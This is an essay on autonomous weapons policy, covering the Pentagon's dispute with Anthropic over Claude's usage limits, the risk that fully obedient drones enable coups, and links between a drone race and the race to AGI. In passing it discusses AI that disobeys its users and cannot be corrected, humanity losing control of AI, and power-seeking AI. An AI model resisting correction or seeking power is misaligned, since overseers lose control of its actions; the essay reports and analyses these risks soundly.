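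The Pentagon has been replacing Claude and has begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it did not use Claude for "war activities". In the same interview, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces in part, he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions, as he described them, go well beyond the two limits Reuters reported and are hard to reconcile with Claude's role in drawing up target lists for the war in Iran. He may have been referring to Anthropic's general terms of use.

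The dispute is good evidence that a government will punish a supplier rather than accept its ban on autonomous weapons, but weaker evidence of a reckless race. The Pentagon may have wanted the option of letting Claude run weapons without planning to use it, and its case in court was about who controls military systems, not Chinese drones. Its worry was also partly reasonable, because a commander needs to know that software will carry out orders in the middle of an operation. Both sides feared a model that would not do what its user intended, a risk that Anthropic attributed to the technology and the Pentagon to Anthropic.

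A refusal by one supplier also has little effect if another takes its place. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close relationships between the armed forces and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. If each of four companies independently had a 70% chance of refusing to supply software for autonomous weapons, the chance that all four would refuse would be only 24%. Companies may also lower their standards. *Signals in the Noise* reports growing concern that AI developers are quietly weakening their safety commitments under competitive pressure, for example by releasing frontier models without published safety evaluations.

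### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to autonomous weapons because they are unreliable, but also because people could misuse ones that obey perfectly. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagined millions or billions of armed drones, controlled by powerful AI, that might defeat any army and could crush dissent at home by following every citizen. Amodei accepts that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracies. But he fears that so few people would be needed to command them that a handful could turn them on their own country, even in a democracy.

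Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly warn that weapons that replace soldiers threaten representative government unless there are safeguards against tyrannical use and sabotage. Soldiers have sometimes stopped a seizure of power by refusing to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. But this protection is unreliable. In 1989, the Chinese government found enough soldiers willing to fire on protesters in Beijing.

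Even a small chance of refusal matters when a plot needs many units. If it needs 20, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is only 12%. If one program commanded every drone, the plotters would need only the cooperation of the people who control the program.

A weapon could in principle refuse an illegal order too, but Aguirre points out that software able to disobey may do so when it should not, and its owners may be unable to correct it, while software that always obeys removes an obstacle to atrocities. The appeals court's reasoning suggests the Pentagon would choose software that always obeys, since the court treated a supplier's ability to make Claude refuse as a security risk.

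No one can yet build such an army from drones, because they still need thousands of people to fly, repair and load them, any of whom could refuse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that China and Russia plan to begin automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030, but Russia has missed such targets before. Cheap drones could also help people resist a dictator, as they have helped Ukraine resist a stronger army. They would be less useful to civilians whose government already controlled the factories and the mobile-phone network.

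A coup might kill far too few people to count as a catastrophe by the usual definition, but it could still lead to one, because a ruler who no longer needed soldiers' consent could more easily order a massacre or a reckless war. Governments could reduce this risk without giving up drones, for instance by requiring several independent officials to authorise their use inside the country. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose placing watchdogs in command centres. A drone race would make such rules harder to pass, because anything that slows a launch can look like an advantage for the enemy.

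### Does a drone race speed up the race to advanced AI?

Rendall and colleagues write mainly about a race between the United States and China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They warn that a country could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of the AI. A race would leave less time to make AI safe, divert money and people from safety research, and encourage secrecy. If governments disagree about what is safe, the least careful of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

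In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Their answers are guesses about technology that did not exist, but they come from people who know the field.

All this counts against a drone race only if the race hastens AGI or makes AGI developers more careless. Rendall and colleagues argue instead that a race to AGI would speed up the automation of warfare. This is more plausible, because better general-purpose AI has obvious military uses, while a program that recognises tanks in a blurred video contributes little to AGI.

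The funding of AI companies also suggests that the drone race and the race to build larger AI models are mostly separate. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul. That is about six times what the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems, and the disputed military contract was worth a quarter of one percent of the sum raised. Companies that can raise this much from investors do not need drone contracts to keep building larger models.

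A drone race could have more influence through politics. The Trump administration already cites the risk of falling behind when it resists AI regulation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. China does not obviously talk or act as if it were racing, at least in public, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell it some powerful chips. But they fear that talk of a race could persuade China to join one. Pictures of Chinese and American combat drones would make such talk more convincing, even though drones are little evidence of who is ahead in AGI.

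Military demand could also make AI research more secretive. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments to restrict exports, censor publications and limit international collaboration to protect their lead in autonomous weapons. These restrictions might slow AI research, which could make it safer, but they would also make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models.

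The same AI model may write invoices and plan air strikes, but an army decides whether to connect it to weapons. A government could forbid that connection and still allow economic uses, so *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint on failures of coordination, goes too far when it argues that states cannot stop military AI without stopping economic AI because the two are inseparable. Checking that a rival had also forbidden the connection would be much harder.

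Aguirre hopes that limits on autonomous weapons would give states practice for governing AGI. Most AI researchers oppose an arms race in such weapons and the public dislikes them, so he considers them the easiest case in which military powers could learn to cooperate. If he is right, the Geneva conference of November 2026 is a bad sign, because states could not even agree to use the word "negotiate". A weapons treaty might also do little to govern AGI if a company built AGI for business or science. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail, and China and the United States could begin it without giving up any drones.
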